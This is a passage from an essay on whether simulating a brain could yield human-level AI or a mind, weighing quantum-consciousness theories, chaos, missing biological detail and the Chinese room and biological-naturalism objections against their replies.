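Penrose looks for this process in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states at once. Penrose proposes that a superposition of two arrangements of matter is unstable, because each arrangement curves spacetime differently. It collapses into one of them after a time

t = ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two arrangements. The more matter is involved, the sooner the collapse.

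Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process happens in microtubules, hollow cylinders of the protein tubulin that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, a tubulin molecule can be in a superposition of two shapes. Many tubulin molecules carry out a quantum computation together until they reach the threshold for collapse. The collapse produces a moment of conscious experience and influences what the neuron does. Ma and Wang (2026) report in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that a collapse every 25 milliseconds, in time with a 40-hertz brain rhythm, would require about 20 billion tubulin molecules, roughly the number in a few thousand neurons.

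The main physical objection is decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition. The inside of a cell is warm, wet and crowded. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimates how long superpositions in the brain could last. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell. One collision is enough to end an ion's superposition, so with N ions that each collide Λ times a second, the whole superposition lasts about 1/(N·Λ) seconds, or around 10^−20 seconds. In a microtubule, the electrical influence of a nearby ion would end a superposition in about 10^−13 seconds. A neuron takes around 10^−3 seconds to fire, ten billion times longer than the microtubule superposition would last.

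Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński reply in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. They agree that superpositions of whole neurons firing are unlikely, but say that Orch OR doesn't need them, and object that Tegmark analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He considered a disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas Orch OR requires a separation only about the size of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. They also object that his formula implies superpositions would be shorter-lived at lower temperatures, contrary to what physicists observe. With their corrections, superpositions would last between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. They add that a gel of the protein actin may shield bundles of microtubules from their surroundings, which could extend this to the timescale of brain activity.

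Another calculation, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives shorter times than theirs.

| Source | Superposition considered | Estimated duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10^−20 to 10^−19 s |
| Tegmark | A disturbance in two places on a microtubule | 10^−13 s |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | 10^−5 to 10^−4 s |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, with shielding by actin gel | 10^−2 to 10^−1 s |
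| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule states disturbed by ions | 10^−9 s |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule states disturbed by electric dipoles | 10^−16 s |

The estimates for microtubules differ by a factor of up to 10^15, and all of them are calculations. The longest estimate depends on the gel working as Hagan and colleagues suppose. Since 2014, according to Ma and Wang, Orch OR's supporters have also considered much faster collapses, which would need superpositions to last only 10^−7 seconds. But a faster collapse requires more matter, in this case about 10^15 tubulin molecules at once, 50,000 times as many as before.

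Recent experiments have found unusual optical behaviour in microtubules. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues studied tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. They predicted that more than 100,000 tryptophan units in microtubule structures could act together and emit light more strongly. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* reports that, in their measurements, free tryptophan re-emitted about 12.4% of the photons it absorbed, separate tubulin units 6.8%, and assembled microtubules 17.6%.

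The increase when tubulin assembles into microtubules suggests a collective effect. But the microtubules were in a buffer solution at 25 °C, and the experimenters supplied the ultraviolet light. The results are not evidence that tubulin in a living neuron can be in two shapes at once, or that such a state would affect the neuron's spikes.

*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes another experiment, which measured how far absorbed energy travels between tryptophan units in microtubules. The distance was 6.6 nanometres, and two anaesthetics reduced it to 5.6 and 5.8. Ma and Wang think that ordinary hopping from one unit to the next cannot easily explain how the energy travels. But even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres.

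If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay their effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave such a drug to eight rats. Under the anaesthetic isoflurane, the rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the ability to right themselves than they had before receiving the drug.

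All the sessions with the drug came after those without it, so the rats may partly have grown used to the anaesthetic. In four rats that did not receive the drug, the anaesthetic also took 69 seconds longer to work over a longer series of sessions. Khan and colleagues calculate that tolerance could account for about 40 seconds of the delay in the main experiment. When they left out eight outliers, the delay was still statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain most of it.

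Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the effect. Microtubules may therefore play some part in anaesthesia. But the rat study did not measure quantum states, and the drug could work without any quantum process, because microtubules also carry materials inside neurons and help synapses change.

The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed another quantum theory. He suggests that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, sheltered in clusters of calcium phosphate, could hold quantum states for seconds or longer, and that they could coordinate the release of neurotransmitter in separate neurons. One test in anaesthetised mice compared two forms of calcium, only one of which has the magnetic property that should matter if he is right. Both forms had the same effect. Other experimenters have reported signs of quantum entanglement in brain scans, but Ma and Wang found no independent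 replication.

Even long-lived quantum states in a living brain would not show that the brain is uncomputable, because a Turing machine can calculate what standard quantum mechanics predicts, though the calculation may take impractically long. Penrose therefore needs the collapse of quantum states to be uncomputable, and none of these experiments tested that. He believes it is because of the argument from Gödel's theorem, and Chalmers observes that anyone who rejects that argument has little reason to accept Penrose's physics.

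### Continuity, chaos and noise

Another argument, from ordinary biology, is that voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary continuously, whereas a digital computer works in separate steps with a limited number of digits. Turing discussed this objection in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete machine, and that a small error in the information about an impulse reaching a neuron could make a large difference to the neuron's output.

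But he argued that the difference would not help a questioner trying to tell a computer from a person by their written answers. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, an analogue machine for solving equations. If someone asks it for the value of π, its answer may be slightly off in a way a digital computer can't predict. The computer can still imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities.

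This deals with outward behaviour, but a continuous system might still compute something that a digital one can't. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an idealised network of simple continuous units can exceed the power of a Turing machine if its connection strengths are real numbers of unlimited precision. A single strength can then have infinitely many digits, which can encode answers that no Turing machine could work out. The first digit might record whether the first Turing machine on a list ever stops, the second digit whether the second one does, and so on. The network only has to read these answers off, so its extra power comes entirely from the infinite amount of information already in its connections.

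Noise removes this advantage. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that any random noise, however small, reduces such networks to the power of a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and is weaker than a Turing machine. The brain is noisy, so it could not store or read the endless digits that the ideal network relies on.

A 1992 letter in Communications of the ACM makes a similar point from an engineer's perspective, in reply to the computer scientist Maurice Wilkes, who had argued that digital computers cannot simulate an analogue brain. Body temperature and blood nutrients vary during the day and affect how neurons work, yet people remain intelligent. The letter estimates that the brain's components are seldom stable to two digits, while even basic digital arithmetic carries six. Hagan and colleagues favour the view that the brain is non-computational, but they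 do not think continuous chemistry at the synapse could make it so, because neurons release neurotransmitter in discrete packets.

Chaos raises a separate problem, since a system can be computable and still impossible to predict for long. Suppose any small difference between a brain and its model doubles every 10 milliseconds. Halving the initial error then keeps the model accurate for only another 10 milliseconds, and making it a thousand times smaller gains about a tenth of a second. No realistic improvement in scanning would let the model match that brain for a day.

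An exact biological copy of a brain would also diverge from the original, because its random noise would be different. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that brains go through meaningful states despite this noise, so they require only that a model's errors be smaller than the noise. Chaos therefore doesn't prevent a simulation from being as intelligent as the person it copies.

### Rules and dualism

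The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human thought does not work by applying explicit rules to symbols, as many AI programs of the time did. Chalmers notes that the brain could still be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, as networks of simple connected units do. A neuron-by-neuron simulation is a model of this kind, with rules for how voltages and synapses change but not for how to recognise a face or follow a joke. Dreyfus's objection is therefore a better argument against writing intelligence as a list of rules than against simulating a brain.

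Dualism threatens brain simulation only in its strong form, which holds that something nonphysical changes what the brain does. Chalmers finds little evidence for this form. If it were true, some neurons would fire, or fail to fire, for reasons that no physical description of the brain includes. Even then, if the influence followed regular patterns, a modeller could add them as further rules.

### Building what a computer cannot simulate

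Even if one of these arguments is right, the brain might still be a mechanism that people could build, as Chalmers replies to Penrose. Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system. Lucas allowed that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might have a mind, though he would no longer call it a machine.

If this reply is right, human-level AI is still possible, but an ordinary computer still could not simulate the brain. The reply also weakens the case that AI will come before long. Chalmers supports that claim partly by arguing that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, which would be false if the brain did something no computer can reproduce. Engineers would first have to identify the unknown process and learn to control it. Nobody can say how long that would take, and faster computers would not solve the problem.

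## The case that brain function depends on detail we have not found

A model of neurons and their wiring might not behave like a brain because it leaves out something that matters, such as a chemical, a type of cell, or the arrangement of proteins in a membrane. Neuroscientists may not yet know what the missing detail is. Someone can hold this view and still accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system and that a computer could in principle calculate everything it does.

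The doubt is most serious if the brain has no scale separation above the level of molecules. Suppose two brains have the same neurons, synapses and voltages at noon but differ in the state of some proteins, and because of this one person solves a problem a minute later and the other doesn't. A neuron-level model represents both brains identically, so it makes the same prediction for both and is wrong about at least one. Adding neurons or using a faster computer won't help, because the model has no variable for the state of the proteins. If such differences had only small, random effects, a model could ignore them as noise under Sandberg and Bostrom's test. But if they regularly affect what people think and do, a neuron-level model will fail.

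### A target that keeps moving

The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, thinks that engineers will eventually build electronic neurons that resemble biological ones as scientists understand them today, but that scientists will by then be studying subtler details that no one has yet observed. He compares AI to space travel. As rockets improved, writers imagined that people would soon colonise the universe, but astronomers were finding that it was far larger than anyone had thought. Similarly, engineers can nearly fit as many transistors on a chip as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that a single neuron is vastly more complex than a transistor.

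Neuroscience has developed this way, from simple summing units to ion channels and then to dendrites. But discovering a detail doesn't show that a model needs it. A new protein, for example, makes the brain harder to simulate only if behaviour depends on it. Loeb gives good reason to distrust confident dates for simulating a brain, but not to think the task impossible. He concedes that research may eventually produce something like human intelligence, and denies only that anyone can say how long it will take. He also expects networks of simple "1950s style neurons" to make whole professions obsolete, so he doesn't think powerful AI has to wait for a faithful model of the brain.

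### Systems that resist modelling

The scientist and AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a stronger claim, that human-level AI is impossible. The argument of Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
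3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

A complex system, in their sense, has parts and boundaries that change over time. It draws energy from outside, depends on its context, and can magnify small differences. They accept that such systems obey the laws of physics, but argue that people can't use those laws to predict what the systems will do. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

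Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of the brain's dynamics. Unlike Penrose, they do not consider those dynamics uncomputable once known. They say a full physical simulation would need the initial quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, as well as a model of the environment. They do allow for partial models, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they compared these to a weather forecast, which reproduces some of what the weather does.

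They also argue that brains are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate the alternative with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Across many players, the average growth per round is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so the average wealth rises by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps playing will win about half the rounds and lose the other half, so the typical growth per round is

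√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

and almost everyone eventually loses nearly all their money. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that data from a non-ergodic system can't guarantee good predictions in new situations, and that this undermines any model of intelligence that learns from past examples.

This is a reasonable warning about models fitted to recorded behaviour. It applies less to an emulation, whose builders would work from the brain's parts and the local rules they follow. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble, even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith warn against generalising from such a simple case, but if they are right that the brain is impossible to model, other features of complex systems must be the reason.

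The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that every other kind of model would fail. He adds that they demand too much accuracy. People drive without predicting traffic perfectly, so a machine could match human drivers without perfect predictions.

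In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) argues that a simulated brain need not predict a particular person's choices. Others have made the same argument about chaos. Forecasters can't say days ahead which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can produce a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Simon also points out that nobody can exactly copy the behaviour of an artificial neural network without knowing its connection strengths. The network is still a computation, so a system can be computable even when its behaviour is hard to predict.

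These replies refute the claim that emulation is mathematically impossible, but they do not provide the missing equations. No one has shown that neuroscientists have equations for even a generic brain that are as good as the ones meteorologists have for moving air and water. The figure of 10^26 particles matters only if a model has to represent individual particles, which again depends on scale separation.

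Rapaport notes that many AI researchers aim to reproduce what people can do rather than how the brain does it. If one of their methods works, human-level AI could arrive without anyone emulating a brain.

### The candidates

Each of the main candidates for the missing detail would add something different to a network of point neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues name several of them.

| Candidate | What it would add | What builders would need to know |
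|---|---|---|
| Computation in dendrites | The effect of an input depends on where it lands and what arrives nearby | The shape of each cell and the receptors on its branches |
| Ion-channel distribution | Cells differ in whether they fire steadily, in bursts, or after inhibition ends | Which channels each cell has, how many, and where |
| Gap junctions | Current flows directly between cells, even when neither fires | Where the junctions are and how well they conduct |
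| Glial cells | They clear away ions and neurotransmitter, and insulate axons, which changes how fast spikes travel | Whether they shape the brain's computations or mainly keep neurons working |
| Plasticity rules | Synapses, and sometimes whole cells, change their responses with experience | How each type of synapse changes, which a single still image can't show |
| Hormones and the body | Signals from outside the brain change how many neurons respond | How the signals vary, and what each neuron does in response |

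Some of these would be easy to add. If two cells have voltages V₁ and V₂, the current through a gap junction between them is roughly

I = g · (V₁ − V₂)

where g is the conductance of the junction. This is one extra term in each neuron's equation. The level of a hormone may need little computation either, because a single slowly changing number can apply to a whole region. The difficulty is more often in the measurements. Electron microscopy, the usual method of mapping synapses, reveals little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has.

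None of the candidates would by itself require a model of every molecule. A modeller can represent thousands of identical channels by their combined conductance, as Hodgkin and Huxley did. If these candidates were the only details missing, the brain could still have scale separation, but at a finer level than point neurons. Researchers have begun to test how much a model can reproduce from wiring alone, using whole-brain models of the fly and a map of signalling between worm neurons.

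### One neuron as a network

The best-known measurement of what point neurons leave out concerns dendrites. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one neuron. Such a network passes numbers through layers of simple units, which add up their inputs much as a point neuron does. The researchers fed simulated neurons random input patterns and trained networks to predict each neuron's voltage and whether it would fire, millisecond by millisecond.

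The researchers first tested an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, which a network with a single unit between its input and output could imitate almost perfectly. They then tested a detailed compartment model of a rat's large pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, with 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 units each. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, a note from the researchers' institute at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, estimates that matching one cortical neuron takes around 600 to 900 point neurons.

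Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors. The current through them depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one layer of 128 units matched it about as well. They also modelled a single dendritic branch with nine synapses. Activating the synapses in sequence towards the cell body had a different effect from activating them in the opposite order, and a network with only four hidden units reproduced the difference. A point neuron has no branches, so it responds the same way to both orders if the synapses are equally strong.

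These results support the missing-detail view by showing that a point neuron leaves out a great deal. If each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain needed 900 units, the total would be about 77 trillion units. That is probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are much smaller. But human pyramidal cells may be more complex than those of rats. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitated a human cell less accurately than a rat cell.

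But the same results are evidence for scale separation. The compartment model solves thousands of equations, and the network that replaced it ran several orders of magnitude faster. At least for the firing of this cell, a much simpler description can replace most of the electrical detail. Beniaguev and colleagues also call the size of their network an upper bound on the size needed, because a smaller network that their training failed to find might work as well.

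The experiment alone is weak evidence for either side. The network imitated a model of a neuron, not a living cell, so the experiment did not test the effect of anything the model leaves out, such as glia or neuromodulators. Because the inputs were random, the experiment shows what a neuron could compute, which may be more than it does compute in a working brain. A close match for one cell also does not guarantee that a network of billions of imitations would behave correctly, because small errors could build up.

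Dendrites may matter for learning as well. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) describes a model in which each neuron received sensory signals in one compartment and feedback from other neurons in another. This separation let neurons in different layers coordinate changes to their synapses, and the network learned to categorise images better than a single-layer network did. If real brains learn this way, an emulation that reproduced every spike but left out the compartments would stop matching the brain once it had to learn something.

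### The same rhythm from different circuits

Even a model with the right kinds of parts needs values for them, such as the strength of each synapse and the number of channels in each cell. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied how precise these values have to be in a circuit that produces a repeating three-part rhythm in the lobster's stomach. Their simplified model had three neurons and seven synapses.

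They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three six each, which makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. They also used five versions of each of two neurons and six versions of the third, which makes 150 combinations. They simulated all 135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000 circuits. In about 4 million, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 fell within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all the circuits simulated.

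These successful circuits were very different. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh nearly always had to be weak.

Measurements of the same neuron in different lobsters show severalfold differences in its ion channels. If a circuit can work with many combinations of values, people building an emulation may not need to measure each value precisely, and a generic brain could work without matching any individual.

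However, almost 98% of the circuits failed. A value that works in one circuit can fail in another, because its effect depends on the circuit's other values. If a hypothetical model contained ten such circuits and a modeller chose the values for each at random, the chance that all ten would work would be 0.022¹⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁷. Modellers would therefore need good measurements, or a model of the process by which living neurons find values that work together.

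The study also shows why wiring is not enough to predict what a circuit does. In one set of examples, Prinz and colleagues kept every synapse at the same strength and changed only the neurons, so a perfect map of the synapses, including their strengths, would have been the same for every circuit. One circuit produced something like the normal rhythm. In another, one neuron fired steadily while the other two were silent, and in a third the bursts came in the wrong order.

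Recordings of activity have the opposite problem. Two circuits with different parameter values can produce the same rhythm, so the rhythm doesn't reveal which values a circuit has. The two might still respond differently to a drug or a neuromodulator. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, and recommend experiments that stimulate or silence particular neurons.

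It is uncertain how far the lobster result applies to real nervous systems. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits can show how much real ones vary. The model also left out dendrites, and a stomach rhythm is a much simpler task than thinking.

### What neuroscientists believe

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) gives some idea of how researchers weigh this evidence. It surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, drawn from experts on the physical basis of memory and from people whose abstracts appeared at a computational neuroscience conference. Despite offers of gift cards worth $75 and $20, only 12.1% of those invited from the first group and 7.3% from the second responded, and about a quarter of the respondents did not finish.

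Low response rates would skew the results if people who find emulation plausible were more likely to reply. The invitation reduced this risk by describing the survey's subject only as the neuroscience of memory. The researchers have an interest in the subject, since Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on how and why we should abolish death.

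Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. But they did not agree on the critical scale, the level of detail needed to read a memory from a brain. Most thought that one could ignore the atomic structure of molecules but would need to capture structures about 500 nanometres across. There was no consensus on the scales in between. A majority thought that one would need the types and locations of at least some individual molecules, which seems to conflict with the majority view that memories do not consist primarily of molecular details. The word "primarily" may explain part of this, and some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation".

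The survey also asked whether a brain preserved with its structure intact under ideal conditions could in theory be used to make an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median probability was 40% if the builders had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal. Many respondents therefore seem to think that structure alone leaves out something important about an individual's cells.

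Survey respondents disagreed about whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory experts gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, although this difference was not statistically significant.

Respondents also estimated when someone would first emulate three species. The table shows the median year for each level of confidence.

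| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are especially rough, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. They are also opinions about a technology that doesn't exist, from people who disagree about what it would have to copy. The survey also required an emulation's behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original animal's, and a less exact emulation could be enough for human-level AI.

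### How much a brain can do without

One reply to the missing-detail view is that brains keep working when their details change. People stay recognisably themselves after a few drinks, and as they lose neurons with age. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that patients keep their long-term memories after surgeons cool them so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops. Blocking the production of new proteins disrupts a memory as it forms, but blocking it six or more days after training doesn't affect recall.

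This is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on the brain's exact electrical state at any moment. It also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's claim that a simulation needs the starting state of every particle, since cooling and rewarming a brain must change much of that state. But it doesn't show which lasting structures store the memories.

Landgrebe and Smith draw the opposite lesson from drugs. Intoxication impairs how the brain works even though it disturbs only some of the brain's processes, and they take this as a sign that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system. Drugs do show that some molecular events affect thought, but not that every molecular event does, and a mildly drunk person still has human-level intelligence.

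A better objection to the argument from tolerance is that leaving something out of a model is more like removing all of it than losing some of it. A brain that survives the random loss of a few glial cells might not survive without any. The brain may also tolerate damage because of processes that a simple model omits. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes evidence that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target level. A model without this self-adjustment could be more fragile than the brain it copies.

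Another reply is that we would expect evolution to favour brains whose parts work even when their details vary. Brains have to grow from a limited set of genetic instructions and keep working while their temperature varies and their proteins wear out and are replaced. A brain that depended on the exact state of each molecule would probably not survive these conditions. The lobster study fits this expectation, but it covers only one small circuit, and for the human brain the argument is a plausible inference that nobody has tested. The argument is also better support for the claim that brains tolerate variation than for the claim that simple models can reproduce them, because evolution could have achieved that tolerance through complicated chemistry.

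The last reply, like Chalmers's answer to Greenfield, is that modellers can add missing details as they find them. They have done so before, with ion channels and dendrites, but that doesn't show that they will be able to add every detail a simulation needs. They will succeed only if the list of necessary details is short enough to finish, scientists can measure each of them throughout a brain, and the resulting model still runs on a real computer.

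Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing the first of these assumptions with what they call a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, then find out which details a model needs to behave like the animal. If adding detail stopped improving the models well before they reached individual molecules, that would be strong evidence of a usable cut-off, at least in small brains. If each new layer of detail kept changing the model's behaviour, Loeb's moving target would be a serious obstacle even to simulating a worm.

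## The case that a simulated brain would not be a mind

Some philosophers and neuroscientists would deny that a simulated brain had a mind even if it reproduced every detail that matters and talked, learned and solved problems just as a person does. If "AI" means something that really thinks or feels, they reject the third premise of the emulation argument, that an emulated brain would be AI.

When critics say that a simulated brain would lack a mind, some mean that it would lack understanding and others mean that it would lack consciousness. Philosophers treat understanding as part of intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there probably is for a bat and probably isn't for a stone.

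### Searle's water pipes

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that running the right program makes a computer literally understand things. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes symbols back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

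Researchers at Berkeley and MIT offered what Searle called the brain simulator reply. They imagined a program that simulates the neuron firings in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. They argued that anyone who denies that the machine understands the story must also deny that the speaker does.

Searle answered by replacing the symbols with a large network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close. After he has made all the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and neither do the pipes. If someone says that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle replies that the man could memorise the network and do all the firings in his imagination, and he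 still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle concludes that the simulator copies "the wrong things about the brain". It reproduces the pattern of firing, but not the causal properties that let a brain produce understanding.

Searle accepts that the brain is a machine, and he says machines can think because humans are such machines. He also allows that people might build a thinking machine out of artificial neurons, or even from different chemistry, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll. He denies only that a simulation would think because of the program it runs. But he doesn't identify the causal properties that produce understanding, so his argument provides no way to tell which machines have them.

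### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) bases an argument about behaviour on a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers write one sensible reply to every sentence a questioner might begin with, then one to everything the questioner might say next, and so on until they have covered every conversation that fits into an hour. They might base the replies on what a particular person would say. The machine only has to find a stored conversation that matches the one so far and print the next line.

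Nobody could build this machine. Even if the questioner had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, 30 turns would require 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ branches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the number is finite, so the machine is possible in principle, which is all Block's argument needs. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet he thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

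This undermines the behavioural definition of intelligence on which Chalmers's third premise relies, but it doesn't show that an emulated brain would be unintelligent. Block thinks intelligence depends on the kind of information processing that produces the behaviour, and an emulation would copy the brain's processing as well as its behaviour. He also accepts that a machine which learned and solved problems by general methods would have an intelligence of its own. By this standard, an emulation has a much stronger claim to intelligence than the conversation machine.

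Block has another argument that does apply to emulations. Chalmers (1995) recounts it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Block imagined the population of China organised so that people interact as the neurons in a brain do, and found it bizarre to suppose that this would create a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that 100 billion neurons produce consciousness, yet they do.

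The same reply weakens the water-pipe example. No single neuron understands Chinese either, so the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole system understands it. The example is also much harder to imagine than it sounds. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses and each carries one signal a second, a man turning one valve a second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of brain activity. People have no experience of anything like this, so their sense that the system couldn't understand Chinese is weak evidence.

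### The biological view

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. On this view, a simulated brain would have to be alive to be conscious. Searle introduced the name for his own view that consciousness is a higher-level property of the brain's biology.

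Seth argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that some kind of computation is enough for consciousness. He points out that simulating a thing doesn't usually produce that thing. A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get wet, and one that simulates digestion doesn't digest food. A simulated brain would be conscious for certain only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which nobody has shown.

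Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain works by prediction. On this theory, perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, which it keeps correcting as new signals arrive. Predictions about signals from inside the body serve mainly to keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits, and Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad. Single cells also work to stay alive by constantly rebuilding their own material, which computers don't do. Seth therefore suspects that consciousness depends on the processes that keep an organism alive, and that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds.

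These considerations give a plausible explanation of why human experience is so concerned with the body. They give less support to the claim that nothing without a metabolism could have any experience. Seth himself says that the first claim is easier to defend, and that his whole case may be wrong. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, the philosopher Johannes Kleiner also argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If machines could have these properties too, being alive would not be what matters for experience.

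### Whether function can be separated from material

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao ask whether anything other than living tissue could do what neurons do. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living neurons with non-living parts would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves. Metabolism limits what a neuron can do from moment to moment, and the neuron's activity also depends on electric fields and very precise timing. One recent study suggests that neurons fire some of their spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, which would mean that their signals are partly a product of the cell's own upkeep.

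Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution has thoroughly entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing. Neurons and glia use ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, as a signal too. Nitric oxide, another signalling chemical, passes straight through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at a great many places. The more of these jobs a part must do, the fewer materials can do them all. For example, Cao argues that although the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, probably no set of green materials could do everything the brain does.

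Cao's claim is only about whether other materials could have the brain's functional organisation. She does not deny that anything with that organisation would be conscious. She therefore disputes the premise that people will be able to emulate a brain, whereas Seth disputes the premise that an emulation would be a mind.

The argument is also stronger against artificial neurons than against software. A chip inside a living brain would have to respond to real nitric oxide. A program that simulates the whole brain needs only to calculate the gas's concentration at enough points, and the number needed depends on scale separation. Cao does point out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation. But she is open to, and even optimistic about, reproducing narrow abilities in other materials, because each ability depends on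 fewer of the brain's properties.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others, gives a different reason to doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory's supporters start from features of experience they consider undeniable and work out what physical properties a system would need to have them. They conclude that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure in a physical system, whose parts must affect one another so that the whole has causal powers that the parts lack separately.

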